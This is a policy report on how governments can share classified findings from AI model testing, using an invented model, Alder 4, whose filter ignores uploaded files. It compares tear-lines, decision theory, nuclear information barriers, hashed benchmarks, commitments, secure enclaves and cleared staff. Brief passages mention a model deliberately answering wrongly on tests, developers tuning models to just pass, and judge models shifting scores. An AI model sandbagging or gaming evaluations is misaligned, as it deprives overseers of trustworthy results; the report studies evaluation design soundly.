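The best evidence on how such summaries work comes from cyber security, where agencies have long turned secret intelligence into unclassified warnings for companies. Early results were poor. Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010) reports that in a GAO survey of 56 industry representatives, only 27% said the government gave them timely and actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent.

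For its 2023 report, GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside organizations, mostly industry groups, what made sharing difficult. Thirteen of the 21 cited limits on sharing classified or sensitive information, ten cited delays, and nine cited a lack of information that companies could act on. One industry council called the warnings vague and said companies wanted technical details and advice on using them. Another pointed to an FBI notice issued in March 2022 about attacks on election officials in October 2021. GAO asked open questions, so an organization that didn't mention delays may still have had trouble with them.

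The cyber-defence agency CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which distributes indicators, or technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined the service in *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). Analysts take some indicators from classified sources, remove the sensitive parts and enter the rest into an unclassified system. The background may stay classified, so a company can receive an address to block without learning who uses it or why it is dangerous.

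The inspectors spoke to eight participants, who said most indicators lacked the context needed to act. Participants also complained that the feed flagged harmless things. Secrecy explains only part of this, because much of the feed comes from companies and other unclassified sources. The inspectors blamed the software and a shortage of staff, among other things.

The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). In 2024, one company supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection. Ten private participants told the inspectors the service was useful, but the inspectors had approached 135 organisations, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

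The Treasury's experience is the most relevant to AI findings, because it has cleared staff and passes unclassified warnings on to banks. In Intelligence Community OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021), Treasury officials complained that agencies sometimes refused their requests for more detail about classified indicators, which left them unable to assess the risk. Treasury's security centre had stopped taking CISA's feed in early 2020 because it wasn't useful. Little had changed by the time of Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), in which Treasury officials reported that agencies often shared declassified threat information without any context. The security centre also reported that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after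 the attackers had become active.

The auditors' overall verdicts are more favourable than these complaints suggest. The 2025 joint report concluded that agencies generally received timely and adequate threat information, with partial exceptions for the Treasury and the Defense Department. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) judged the department's own sharing adequate and found that the problems had not significantly harmed it. But these auditors were mainly checking whether agencies had followed a law and their own procedures, not whether warnings stopped attacks. GAO criticised the government's 2023 plan for improving threat sharing because it had no measures of results.

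An AI finding should be easier to share well than millions of indicators, because it concerns one model and one developer, who can ask questions. But agencies refused details even to the Treasury, a cabinet department with cleared staff, and a private company without cleared staff would probably have more trouble getting them.

### Why writers hold back, and why they may cut too much

Agencies have good reasons to be careful. They may write different versions for different readers, who could then share what they know. If the developer knows about the uploaded files, a regulator knows that the targets were ports and a legislator's aide knows the score band, leaks from all three would let someone piece together much of the Alder report. Omissions can also reveal information. If tear-lines always include the sentence "Testers found no weakness" when a filter is sound, readers can infer from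 its absence that testers found one.

Officials at Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, told the inspectors in 2021 that its units might hold information back because earlier material had reached unauthorised recipients or been compromised. The Justice Department worried that nobody had thoroughly vetted the participants in CISA's feed. CyberScoop reported that officials from Justice and the Pentagon also said some organisations feared that sharing could jeopardise ongoing operations.

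Hiding the threshold is also meant to stop a developer from tuning its model to score 14. But the developer would need to measure the model's score, which is hard when the 60 tasks are secret. It could build a similar test and hope that the results matched. Keeping the tasks secret therefore already prevents much of this tuning, which weakens the case for hiding rough scores as well.

The opposite worry is that the writer will leave out too much, because she could lose her clearance or face prosecution if a sentence exposes a source. If leaving a sentence out leads a developer to release a model with a broken filter, other people bear the harm, and hardly anyone will know that the sentence existed. Even the unclassified 2025 joint report on information sharing opens with a warning that disclosing it without authority may bring administrative, civil or criminal penalties.

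The 2009 order provides for sanctions against officials who classify information improperly, as well as those who disclose it without authorization, and Directive 209 makes agencies justify a refusal to write a tear-line. But the writer of Tear-line A has neither classified information improperly nor refused to write a tear-line. She delivered one on time, though it is nearly empty. Another intelligence agency could ask for more, but the developer has no right to do so.

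It is hard to measure how often this happens, because only cleared people can compare a tear-line with the full report. Some of them think agencies keep too much secret. In 2021, officials at the Energy Department and two defence agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, told inspectors that restrictive or excessive classification made threat information hard to share. These agencies handle secrets every day and have no obvious bias towards openness.

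The arguments for caution apply mainly to the source, the tasks, the threshold and the unrepaired flaw, and much less to the testers' low confidence in Alder's safeguards. An attacker can try the public model himself, so he gains little from hearing that testing was limited, but the developer gains a clear reason to keep testing before release.

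## How much a decision-maker loses when detail is removed

Removing a detail may ruin a finding for one reader and make no difference to another. Decision theorists can measure this difference by treating the full finding as a signal about what the model is really like, and a summary as a coarser signal of the same fact. The harm to a reader is the extra loss they should expect from deciding with the summary instead of the full finding.

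### Blackwell's theorem

The basic result comes from *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), which ranks experiments by the expected losses that people can achieve after seeing the outcomes. It implies that no decision-maker can expect to do better with a summary of a finding than with the finding itself. This holds whether the writer cuts, merges or rounds details, or even adds random errors, as long as she works only from the finding and adds no knowledge of her own about the model.

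In symbols, θ is the true state of the model, s is the full finding and t is the summary. P(s | θ) is the chance that testers produce finding s when the state is θ, and G(t | s) is the chance that the writer turns s into t. The chance that a reader sees summary t in state θ is then:

Q(t | θ) = Σₛ G(t | s) · P(s | θ)

G depends on s but not on θ, which is the condition that the writer adds nothing of her own. Now let p(θ) be the probability the reader gives each state beforehand, and L(a, θ) her loss if she takes action a in state θ. The lowest loss she can expect with the finding, summing over findings and states, is:

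V(P) = Σₛ minₐ Σθ p(θ) · P(s | θ) · L(a, θ)

V(Q) is the same expression with t and Q in place of s and P. The theorem is that V(P) ≤ V(Q) for any probabilities, actions and losses.

A reader with the full finding could write the summary herself, using the writer's rule G, and then act on that alone. So she can always do as well as someone who sees only the summary, and sometimes better.

Conversely, if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, coarsening the first can produce the second. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with two possible states and left the rest open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) extended the result to experiments with any number of outcomes. So if a writer has two possible summaries and can't derive either from the other, some decisions will go better with one and some with the other.

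The theorem covers only the reader's own losses, so it does not justify publishing everything. An attacker who reads the same text will also make better decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose whether to release it now, secure it before release, or hold it back. Securing it means tightening its filters and its protection against theft. The probabilities and losses in this example are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

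| Action | Harmless (probability 0.7) | Dangerous only with safeguards off (0.2) | Dangerous even with safeguards on (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Secure, then release | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| Hold | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With no information, the developer has to pick one action for all three states:

- Release: 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 11
- Secure, then release: 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8
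- Hold: 20

Without the finding, the decision-maker secures the model and expects to lose 7.8. With the full finding, it can release a harmless model, secure one that is dangerous only with safeguards off, and hold one that is dangerous even with them on. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.4. The full finding is therefore worth 7.8 − 2.4 = 5.4.

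Now suppose officials share only a capability summary, which reads "harmless" or "dangerous" and so merges the two dangerous states. If it reads "harmless", the developer releases the model and loses nothing. If it reads "dangerous", which has a probability of 0.3, there is a two-thirds chance that the safeguards work and a one-third chance that they don't. The expected loss is then 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 100, or about 36.7, for releasing, 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 60, or about 21.3, for securing, and 20 for holding. The developer therefore holds, and its overall expected loss is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.0. The summary reduces the expected loss by 1.8, while the full finding would reduce it by 5.4, so the summary keeps one third of the finding's value.

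A safeguard summary would instead read "safe with safeguards on" or "dangerous even with safeguards on", merging the first two states. It reads "safe" with probability 0.9, in which case there is a 7/9 chance that the model is harmless and a 2/9 chance that it is dangerous without safeguards. Releasing then has an expected loss of 2/9 × 5, or about 1.1, compared with 2 for securing and 20 for holding. The developer therefore releases if the summary reads "safe" and holds otherwise, for an overall expected loss of 0.9 × 10/9 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.0. This saves 4.8 of a possible 5.4, or eight ninths.

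Each summary leads the developer to the wrong decision only when the model is dangerous with safeguards off but safe with them on. With the capability summary, the developer holds back a model it only needed to secure, and its loss is 18 higher than necessary. With the safeguard summary, it releases a model it should have secured, and its loss is only 3 higher than necessary.

The capability summary is more useful than the safeguard summary for a different decision. The developer's head of security has to choose between ordinary and heavy protection for the model's weights. Ordinary protection leads to a loss of 0 if the model is harmless and 50 if it is dangerous in either way, while heavy protection leads to a loss of 5 whatever the model is like. With no information she chooses heavy protection and loses 5. The full finding cuts her expected loss to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and so does the capability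 summary, because she only needs to know what a thief would get. With the safeguard summary she would still choose heavy protection every time and lose 5, so it has no value for her decision, even though it kept eight ninths of the full finding's value for the release decision.

All this assumes that the reader knows how the writer produces the summary. Suppose the writer reports "safe with safeguards on" whatever the testers found, as the second sample tear-line for Alder 4 wrongly did, and the developer believes it. The developer then releases every model and expects to lose 11, more than the 7.8 it would expect to lose if it knew nothing. If it knew that the writer always reported this, it would ignore the summary and secure the model.

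Engineers have tried to fix this by building the rule into a device or protocol that both sides can inspect. The writer can then share the result without revealing the test, and the reader has less need to trust the writer.

### Pass/fail devices from nuclear inspection

Arms-control inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear warhead, but the owner can't let them learn how the warhead is built. An information barrier between the detector and the inspector compares the measurements with a criterion both sides have agreed on, and displays only a pass or a fail.

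*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes two prototype devices for checking whether a container held the declared material. A detector measured gamma rays from the container, software checked whether they matched that material, and a green or red light showed the result. The device then deleted everything it had recorded. In June 2009 the two countries successfully tested both prototypes on a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt. They swapped roles, so Norway played the state with nuclear weapons.

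Testing real plutonium was harder. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the barrier could by then check in a laboratory whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio. The team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. These tests helped them estimate how often the barrier would give a wrong result. They were still working out how to interpret a pass or fail when only the owner's government knew the true ratio, and they described the barrier as a research tool.

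When the only output is a coloured light, the value of the result depends on whether people trust the box. Hoibraten (2011) made the same point about the Norwegian and British design. The teams used ordinary commercial parts, and the host could swap out any module that inspectors asked to examine. After use, however, inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

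Other researchers compare each warhead with a "template", an object already known to be genuine. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way to compare two objects without acquiring data about either, so no secret data has to be deleted. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), the inspector gets only a few neutron counts, not a full spectrum. But the comparison is worthless if the template is fake, and establishing that it is genuine takes classified knowledge of a country's stockpile, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) acknowledges.

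An AI version of the device would run the NSA's 60 secret tasks on Alder 4, an invented model, without its safeguards. It would show a red light because Alder 4's score of 21 is above the threshold of 15, but a score of 60 would produce the same light. That may be enough for an official who only has to apply a label. It is also enough for a weapons inspector, who can reject a container without anyone having to repair it. An engineer couldn't tell from the red light which tasks the model solved or how, and she couldn't check the transcripts because the device would have deleted them.

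The developer could change the model and run the test again. With enough runs, though, she could tune the model until it only just passed, so officials would have to limit how often she ran the test.

### Benchmarks with hashed answers

Hashing lets a developer check answers against an answer key without reading it. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The string is easy to compute, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them.

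In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed doing the same for exams on dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism. Experts write questions and hash the correct answers. An auditor sends each question to the other experts, who answer it and hash their answers too. The auditor discards any question on which the hashes disagree, without needing to know the answers, and publishes the remaining questions in plain text with the hashes. A developer can then put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and look for matches.

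The answers have to be unambiguous, because changing one character changes the whole hash. They also have to be hard to guess, because anyone can find the answer to a yes-or-no question in two tries. To slow guessing down, Bricman suggests a hash function that takes about a minute to compute on one core of a consumer processor. At that speed, someone with a list of 10,000 chemical names would need about a week to try them all on one question. With a thousand cores, it would take ten minutes. The protocol mixes the question into each hash, so attackers can't reuse their work on other questions, but they can ask a language model which answers to try first. Bricman accepts this and aims only to make guessing take too much computation to be attractive.

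Bricman worked through possible attacks but did not report a trial with a model. The protocol does not stop a developer from lying about its score or a model from giving wrong answers on purpose.

An engineer would learn more from a hashmark than from a red light, since she could see which questions the model got right. But she couldn't tell how close the wrong answers were, because a nearly correct answer scores the same as nonsense. Short factual answers would also be poor evidence of whether Alder 4 could break into a port's control system, and they would not reveal the gap in its filter for uploaded files.

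This method suits classified tests poorly because it makes the questions public, and in many government tests the questions are secret as well as the answers. Anyone who guesses an answer correctly can also confirm it by checking it against the hash. Cleared scientists must avoid giving that kind of confirmation about published nuclear weapons information.

### Committing to a secret test in advance

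A developer may also suspect that testers changed the questions or lowered the threshold after seeing its score. Testers can address this by publishing a hash of the tasks, scoring rules and threshold before the test. Later, they show the originals to someone cleared to see them, who hashes them again and checks that the two hashes match. Testers need to add a long random string to the material before hashing it. If they hashed Alder's threshold alone, an outsider could find it by hashing every number from 0 to 60.

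Most recent proposals come from researchers worried about models training on public tests. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed PeerBench, a platform on which contributors commit to hashes of their questions and answers, and later reveal a random selection for others to check. They have put a prototype online. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) also requires freezing the competing models before the exam, running them all in the same way, and releasing the material afterwards. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, keeps one set of cases private and attaches a hash to every case so that a third party can audit the set without seeing it.

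Blinding the judges can matter as much as recording a hash. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain. In its pilot, language models acting as judges changed their scores on some tasks after the hidden information was revealed.

PeerBench and the Olympiad rely on eventually making the questions public, which could take decades for a classified test. Officials could instead show the originals to a cleared inspector or judge. That could help Alder's developer if it challenged the model's designation, because the inspector could confirm that the threshold was set at 15 before the test began. It wouldn't help if the test was bad from the start. Wohnig and colleagues object that private benchmarks give authority to their curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring. The NSA would still have most of that authority after publishing a hash.

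A commitment contains nothing an engineer could use to repair the model. Even outside government, hiding test answers can make it harder to analyze a model's errors in detail, according to *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025).

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer, where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. An evaluator can use one to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions.

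One side starts the enclave, often on a rented cloud machine. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running, which both sides use to check that it is the software they agreed to. The developer sends in encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions. Each side reviews the other's code, sometimes with parts blacked out, and nothing runs until both approve. The enclave sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, then shuts down. Both sides still have to trust that the chipmaker and the cloud company won't conspire against them.

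OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. The old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

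*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used an enclave to produce a single score and a signed record tying it to hashes of the model and the test. Users could later check that the model answering them was the one the auditors had scored, which would help if a developer changed the model after the test. Because Amazon's enclaves used ordinary processors, the prototype generated only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. The researchers also had to compress the model, Llama 3.1, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge exam from 58.9% to 51.4%.

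Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which add less than 5% overhead. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had used these enclaves to protect real secrets on both sides in tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects that included chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content.

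*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges gaps in the protection. Google could not rebuild all its software from open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran beside its prompts, a limit it knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running. The arrangement placed a lot of trust in the company under test, because Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and helped to check the enclave.

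With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a computation produced a certain result without revealing what went into it, and nobody has to trust the hardware. But such audits run several orders of magnitude slower than normal use of the model, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running language models in hardware enclaves as becoming practical.

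In the double-blind test, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs. The drawback for engineers is that the developer had no logs to study and depended on the testers for any detail, as it would after a classified test.

The two sides could agree on a more useful output. Before testing Alder 4, they could write code that sorts successful attacks by route, such as typed messages, long conversations or uploaded files, and reports only which routes worked. If the code reported "uploaded files", the developer could start looking for the flaw without learning anything about ports, the CIA's source or the score. In Blackwell's terms, the enclave enforces G, the rule that turns the finding into a summary, but people still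 have to choose that rule.

CAISI is already researching confidential testing with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason to keep models, data or benchmarks confidential, though it does not mention classified tests. The NSA would probably not put secret tasks in a commercial cloud, however good the encryption. It could more plausibly run an enclave on its own machines, where the encryption would protect the developer's weights from government staff. Officials would still have to declassify the words "uploaded files" before the developer's engineers could read them.

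## Cleared staff at companies, regulators and testing institutes

Officials can clear someone at the company to read a classified finding instead of removing the secrets from it. American defence contractors have worked this way for decades, so the rules are detailed. But officials wrote them for companies that make things for the government, while AI developers sell mostly to other customers.

### How a company gets access

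A company needs a clearance of its own, usually called a facility clearance, as well as clearances for the employees who will read the secrets. It can't apply for the company clearance itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, at a point when the company must have classified access to take part in a contract or agreement, according to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations. These rules are in title 32, part 117.)

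An AI developer may struggle to meet that condition, because it can hand over a model for testing without seeing any classified information. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide for contractors, lists the lack of an obvious need for access as one of the common reasons officials reject sponsorships. A sponsor could avoid this problem by stating in the testing agreement that the developer will receive classified findings and respond to them.

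The company must be organised under American law and located in the United States. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats must all hold clearances. If a foreign investor could use its power over the company to get secrets or disrupt classified work, the company is ineligible until it puts protective measures in place, according to the eCFR. Gulf state funds have invested in several leading AI developers, though a small stake with no say in management might not make a company ineligible. An industry representative complained in March 2026 that companies take months to answer the ownership form's question about agreements with foreign persons, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

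The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) directs companies to request no more employee clearances than their classified work requires, and forbids them to build up a "cache of cleared employees". So the developer of Alder 4, the invented model from earlier sections, couldn't request clearances for twenty filter engineers this year in case the NSA finds something next year.

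Many of those engineers would not qualify anyway, because AI developers recruit worldwide. Officials can give a non-citizen limited access in rare cases, if she has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. Even then, she can't see Top Secret information, Restricted Data or intelligence. If the person who understands Alder's filter best is Canadian, she can't read the full report.

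Permission to read secrets doesn't include permission to keep them. For that, the company needs an approved room and approved computers.

An agency has two options short of a full company clearance. It can sponsor a limited company clearance for one narrowly defined agreement, if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. It can also give access to an individual it chooses, outside the contractor programme. For example, the NSA could clear one person from Alder's developer and have her read the report in an NSA building, so the company wouldn't store any of it. Clearing an individual looks like the most practical arrangement for a finding about a single model.

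### How long it takes

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets most contractors and their staff. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported the averages that DCSA gave an industry committee in September 2026. The only figure for company clearances is a target that DCSA (2026) set in its June plan. The figures for rooms and computers come from the committee's March minutes.

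| Approval | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 243 days | Average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate, 126 to decide |
| Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 197 days | Average: 21 to start the case, 59 to investigate, 117 to decide |
| Facility clearance | 14 days for 90% of cases | A target, counted from receipt of the company's package |
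| Secure facility | 12 to 18 months | An industry representative's estimate |
| Classified computer system | 64 days | Average time to authorise |

A developer that started the Secret clearance process when the NSA contacted it would still be waiting more than five months after the executive order's 30-day testing window closed.

Comparisons with older figures are unreliable. Until this year, officials usually reported only the fastest 90% of cases, but they now count all of them. According to the Performance Accountability Council's government-wide *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, investigations for high-risk positions, including those for Top Secret clearances, took 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new one. GAO also found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more, and that much of what agencies reported for 2020 to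 2024 understated how long clearances take.

Investigations have become faster since last year, but the queue is growing again. It rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

DCSA publishes no actual processing time for facility clearances. Jones reports that the agency handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. The 14-day target would therefore leave out much of the time a new applicant spends seeking a clearance.

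Officials can grant an employee temporary access, normally for up to a year, if they have found nothing against her. A temporary Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, and non-citizens can't get one. It is quickest to choose someone who already holds a clearance from an earlier job, since agencies are supposed to accept each other's decisions.

### What a liaison can do with the Alder report

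Suppose the developer's deputy head of security is a former Air Force officer whose Top Secret clearance is still current. The NSA agrees that she needs to know what its testers found, and she reads the whole report in an NSA reading room. She learns that Alder's filter checks what users type but ignores the files they upload. The company has scheduled the release for three weeks later.

| What she might do next | Is it allowed? |
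|---|---|
| Explain to the testers how the filter works | Yes, because this is the company's own information |
| Discuss the flaw with a colleague | Only if he is cleared, needs to know, and they talk in an approved place |
| Ask the NSA to declassify the sentence about uploads | Yes |
| Advise the chief executive to delay the release | Probably, if she gives no classified reason |
| Tell a filter engineer to look at uploaded files | No |
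| File a bug report in the company's tracker | No, even in her own words |
| Train the filter on transcripts of the four successful attacks | Not on the company's ordinary computers |

The engineers therefore learn nothing about the finding from her, even though they work at the same company and perhaps in the same building.

A hint would cause the same problem as a bug report. If she returns from the NSA and asks for an urgent check of uploads, she reveals the classified sentence. Asking for a check of every route into the model would reveal much less, though her colleagues would still guess that the testers had found something. The company could prevent that by agreeing beforehand to run the same full check after every government test, whatever the result. It might then find the flaw without her help, but it wouldn't know where to look, and the NSA's testers found the flaw only because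 they thought of trying files.

Clearing a developer's engineers isn't enough to let the company fix a flaw described in a classified report. Cleared engineers could read the report and write a fix in a secure room, on approved computers, but uncleared colleagues will have to review, run and maintain the code once it goes into the commercial product. Anyone who sees a new function that scans uploaded files can tell what the old filter missed. An official would therefore have to clear the fix for release, and an official willing to do that could have cleared the sentence describing the flaw.

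The liaison's knowledge can also create problems. If an uncleared engineer independently suggests checking uploads, she can't tell him he is right. If she approves his project over others, the company may later struggle to prove that he found the flaw independently. The developer might reasonably keep her out of decisions about the filter, which means choosing a liaison who understands it well enough to question the testers but doesn't run it.

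She is much more useful before the finding leaves the NSA. She could point out that the sentence about uploads contains nothing about ports or the CIA's source, and that her engineers could start work on it today. She could also compare the summary for uncleared readers with the full report, and would probably catch the misleading "found no danger" tear-line about Alder's safeguards. She can also formally challenge a marking, though probably not within three weeks.

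A liaison at a regulator has an easier job because an official can restrict a model without knowing how to repair it. The regulator would still need an unclassified explanation to give the company.

### Cleared people in other industries

The United States has given security clearances to staff at power companies, banks and state governments. President Obama's Executive Order 13549 of 2010 set up a common system for giving state, local and private-sector officials access to classified information, normally up to the Secret level. His Executive Order 13636 of 2013 told the Department of Homeland Security to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies. It also called for bringing private-sector experts into government temporarily to advise on what information companies could use. An engineer from an AI company on loan to the NSA could give similar advice on AI findings,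 because she would know which details her former colleagues needed.

Clearances alone did not guarantee that staff received information, because the agency that holds a secret still decides whether to share it. Even the Treasury's cleared staff had trouble getting details from other agencies.

The 2013 order also expanded Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. Under this programme, the government gives secret indicators of attacks to a few cleared internet and security companies. They load the indicators into secured equipment, screen their customers' traffic and block whatever matches. The customers need no clearances because they never see the indicators.

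Few customers joined at first. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that by May 2014 about 40 organisations were taking part and another 22 had signed agreements to join. The inspector general attributed the slow growth to limited outreach and resources, and also found that the indicators varied in quality, partly because analysts reviewed them by hand.

The programme grew out of a 2011 pilot with defence contractors, which Carnegie Mellon University evaluated. The pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two of the detections relied on NSA data that the companies did not already have. The sample was small and came from companies with unusually good security teams, and the NSA may have held back its best indicators from an early trial. The result is still relevant to AI testing, because a developer that attacks its own filters thoroughly may already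 know much of what it would learn from a classified test. In that case, the liaison adds little.

This arrangement suits AI findings that identify something to look for. A cleared cloud company could screen requests to Alder 4 for the names of vulnerable port equipment, much as Anthropic uses nuclear indicators from government experts to help recognise dangerous conversations. The cloud company could not repair a filter that never opens uploaded files. The developer would also have to let another company read its users' requests, which many customers would hate.

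### Cleared staff in AI so far

Some AI developers already employ people with security clearances. When OpenAI announced in January 2025 that its models would run at Los Alamos National Laboratory, it said that its cleared researchers would advise on safety in nuclear work. This shows that a developer can involve cleared technical staff in secret work, not only lawyers or former officials. There is no public information on how many cleared staff the leading developers have, or on whether any of them receive evaluation findings.

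The most relevant official policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, three days after the executive order on frontier models. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing models together and "assisting with personnel vetting".

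The vetting clause could mean helping developers get clearances for their staff. But its purpose is to protect AI technology, including from rivals who copy a model by training on its answers, so it may only mean screening employees for spies. Joint testing looks more promising because a company's own testers might see a weakness as it emerged, though they would need clearances if the test used secret tasks. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to share findings, and like the executive order, it gives companies no enforceable rights.

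The memorandum also calls for a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who can help agencies. If officials cleared these specialists in advance, agencies could call on them within days, but the memorandum doesn't mention clearances for the reserve. A member who also works for a developer would face the same limits back at work as Alder's liaison.

Congress has concentrated on preventing the theft of AI technology. The intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, passed as part of that year's defence bill, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting the technology. Written guidance can reach far more engineers than a cleared liaison can, but they won't learn from it what is wrong with a particular model.

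Government institutes need cleared staff too. According to its job advertisements, UK AISI requires a basic security check for everyone, strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and has some roles that need higher clearance. This lets the institute employ researchers who could not easily get high-level clearance, while a smaller group deals with the security agencies. CAISI works with agencies that have many cleared staff, but it hasn't published how many of its own people are cleared to read those agencies' findings.

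### Dependence, cost and independence

A company with a cleared liaison depends on the agency that gave her access. DCSA can end a company's clearance once it no longer needs one, and the company then has to return or dispose of its classified material. Memorandum 11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as aimed at AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A developer that refused some military use could therefore lose a contract, then the clearance that depended on it, and then access to the government's findings about its own model.

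Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence, so they could keep this channel open during a dispute. Individuals also have some protection. The Pentagon's hearings office told the industry committee that in the past year it had reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons for denying or revoking a clearance, and had rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. But an agency can shut out a liaison without revoking her clearance, by deciding that she no longer needs to know the information.

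Companies without a liaison also depend on the agency, and they have nobody who can tell whether a summary is accurate. That seems reason enough to accept the arrangement, provided the developer keeps testing its own models and doesn't treat the liaison's silence as good news. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that companies in the voluntary framework may face more probing questions about their model designs, training data and test results.

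Large firms have an advantage because they can afford security officers and secure rooms, and many already have classified contracts and therefore sponsors. A start-up might wait a year or more for a room it would rarely use. The government does not charge for processing clearances, and a pilot under the 2025 defence authorisation act lets small contractors and universities do secret work on a provider's shared systems. Reading findings in a government building would be even cheaper. For models above the cyber threshold, the cost probably matters little, because the companies that can build them are rich. Access is harder for small firms that make filters or test models for others, which may have the right engineers but no agency willing to sponsor them.

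Independence is a more serious problem for the testing institutes. The November 2026 Associated Press article on ABC News describes reactions to the White House asking CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Critics feared that politics would influence decisions on cyber security and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings could be changed or played down to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

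The centre's director held the post for only days after being hired in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The White House became involved well before the article appeared. In October, Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

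More money would improve the testing, but it wouldn't show outsiders whether anyone had softened the results. When the centre published its evaluations, other researchers could compare them with their own. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing them. If a cleared employee now thinks a superior has softened a classified finding, she can't warn the developer's engineers or the press. She can complain to an inspector general or go to the intelligence committees through official channels, but both routes are slow and would put her career at risk. A cleared liaison at the developer who had read the original finding would be more likely to notice the change, but couldn't tell the public either.

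## Turning secret nuclear findings into a filter a company can run

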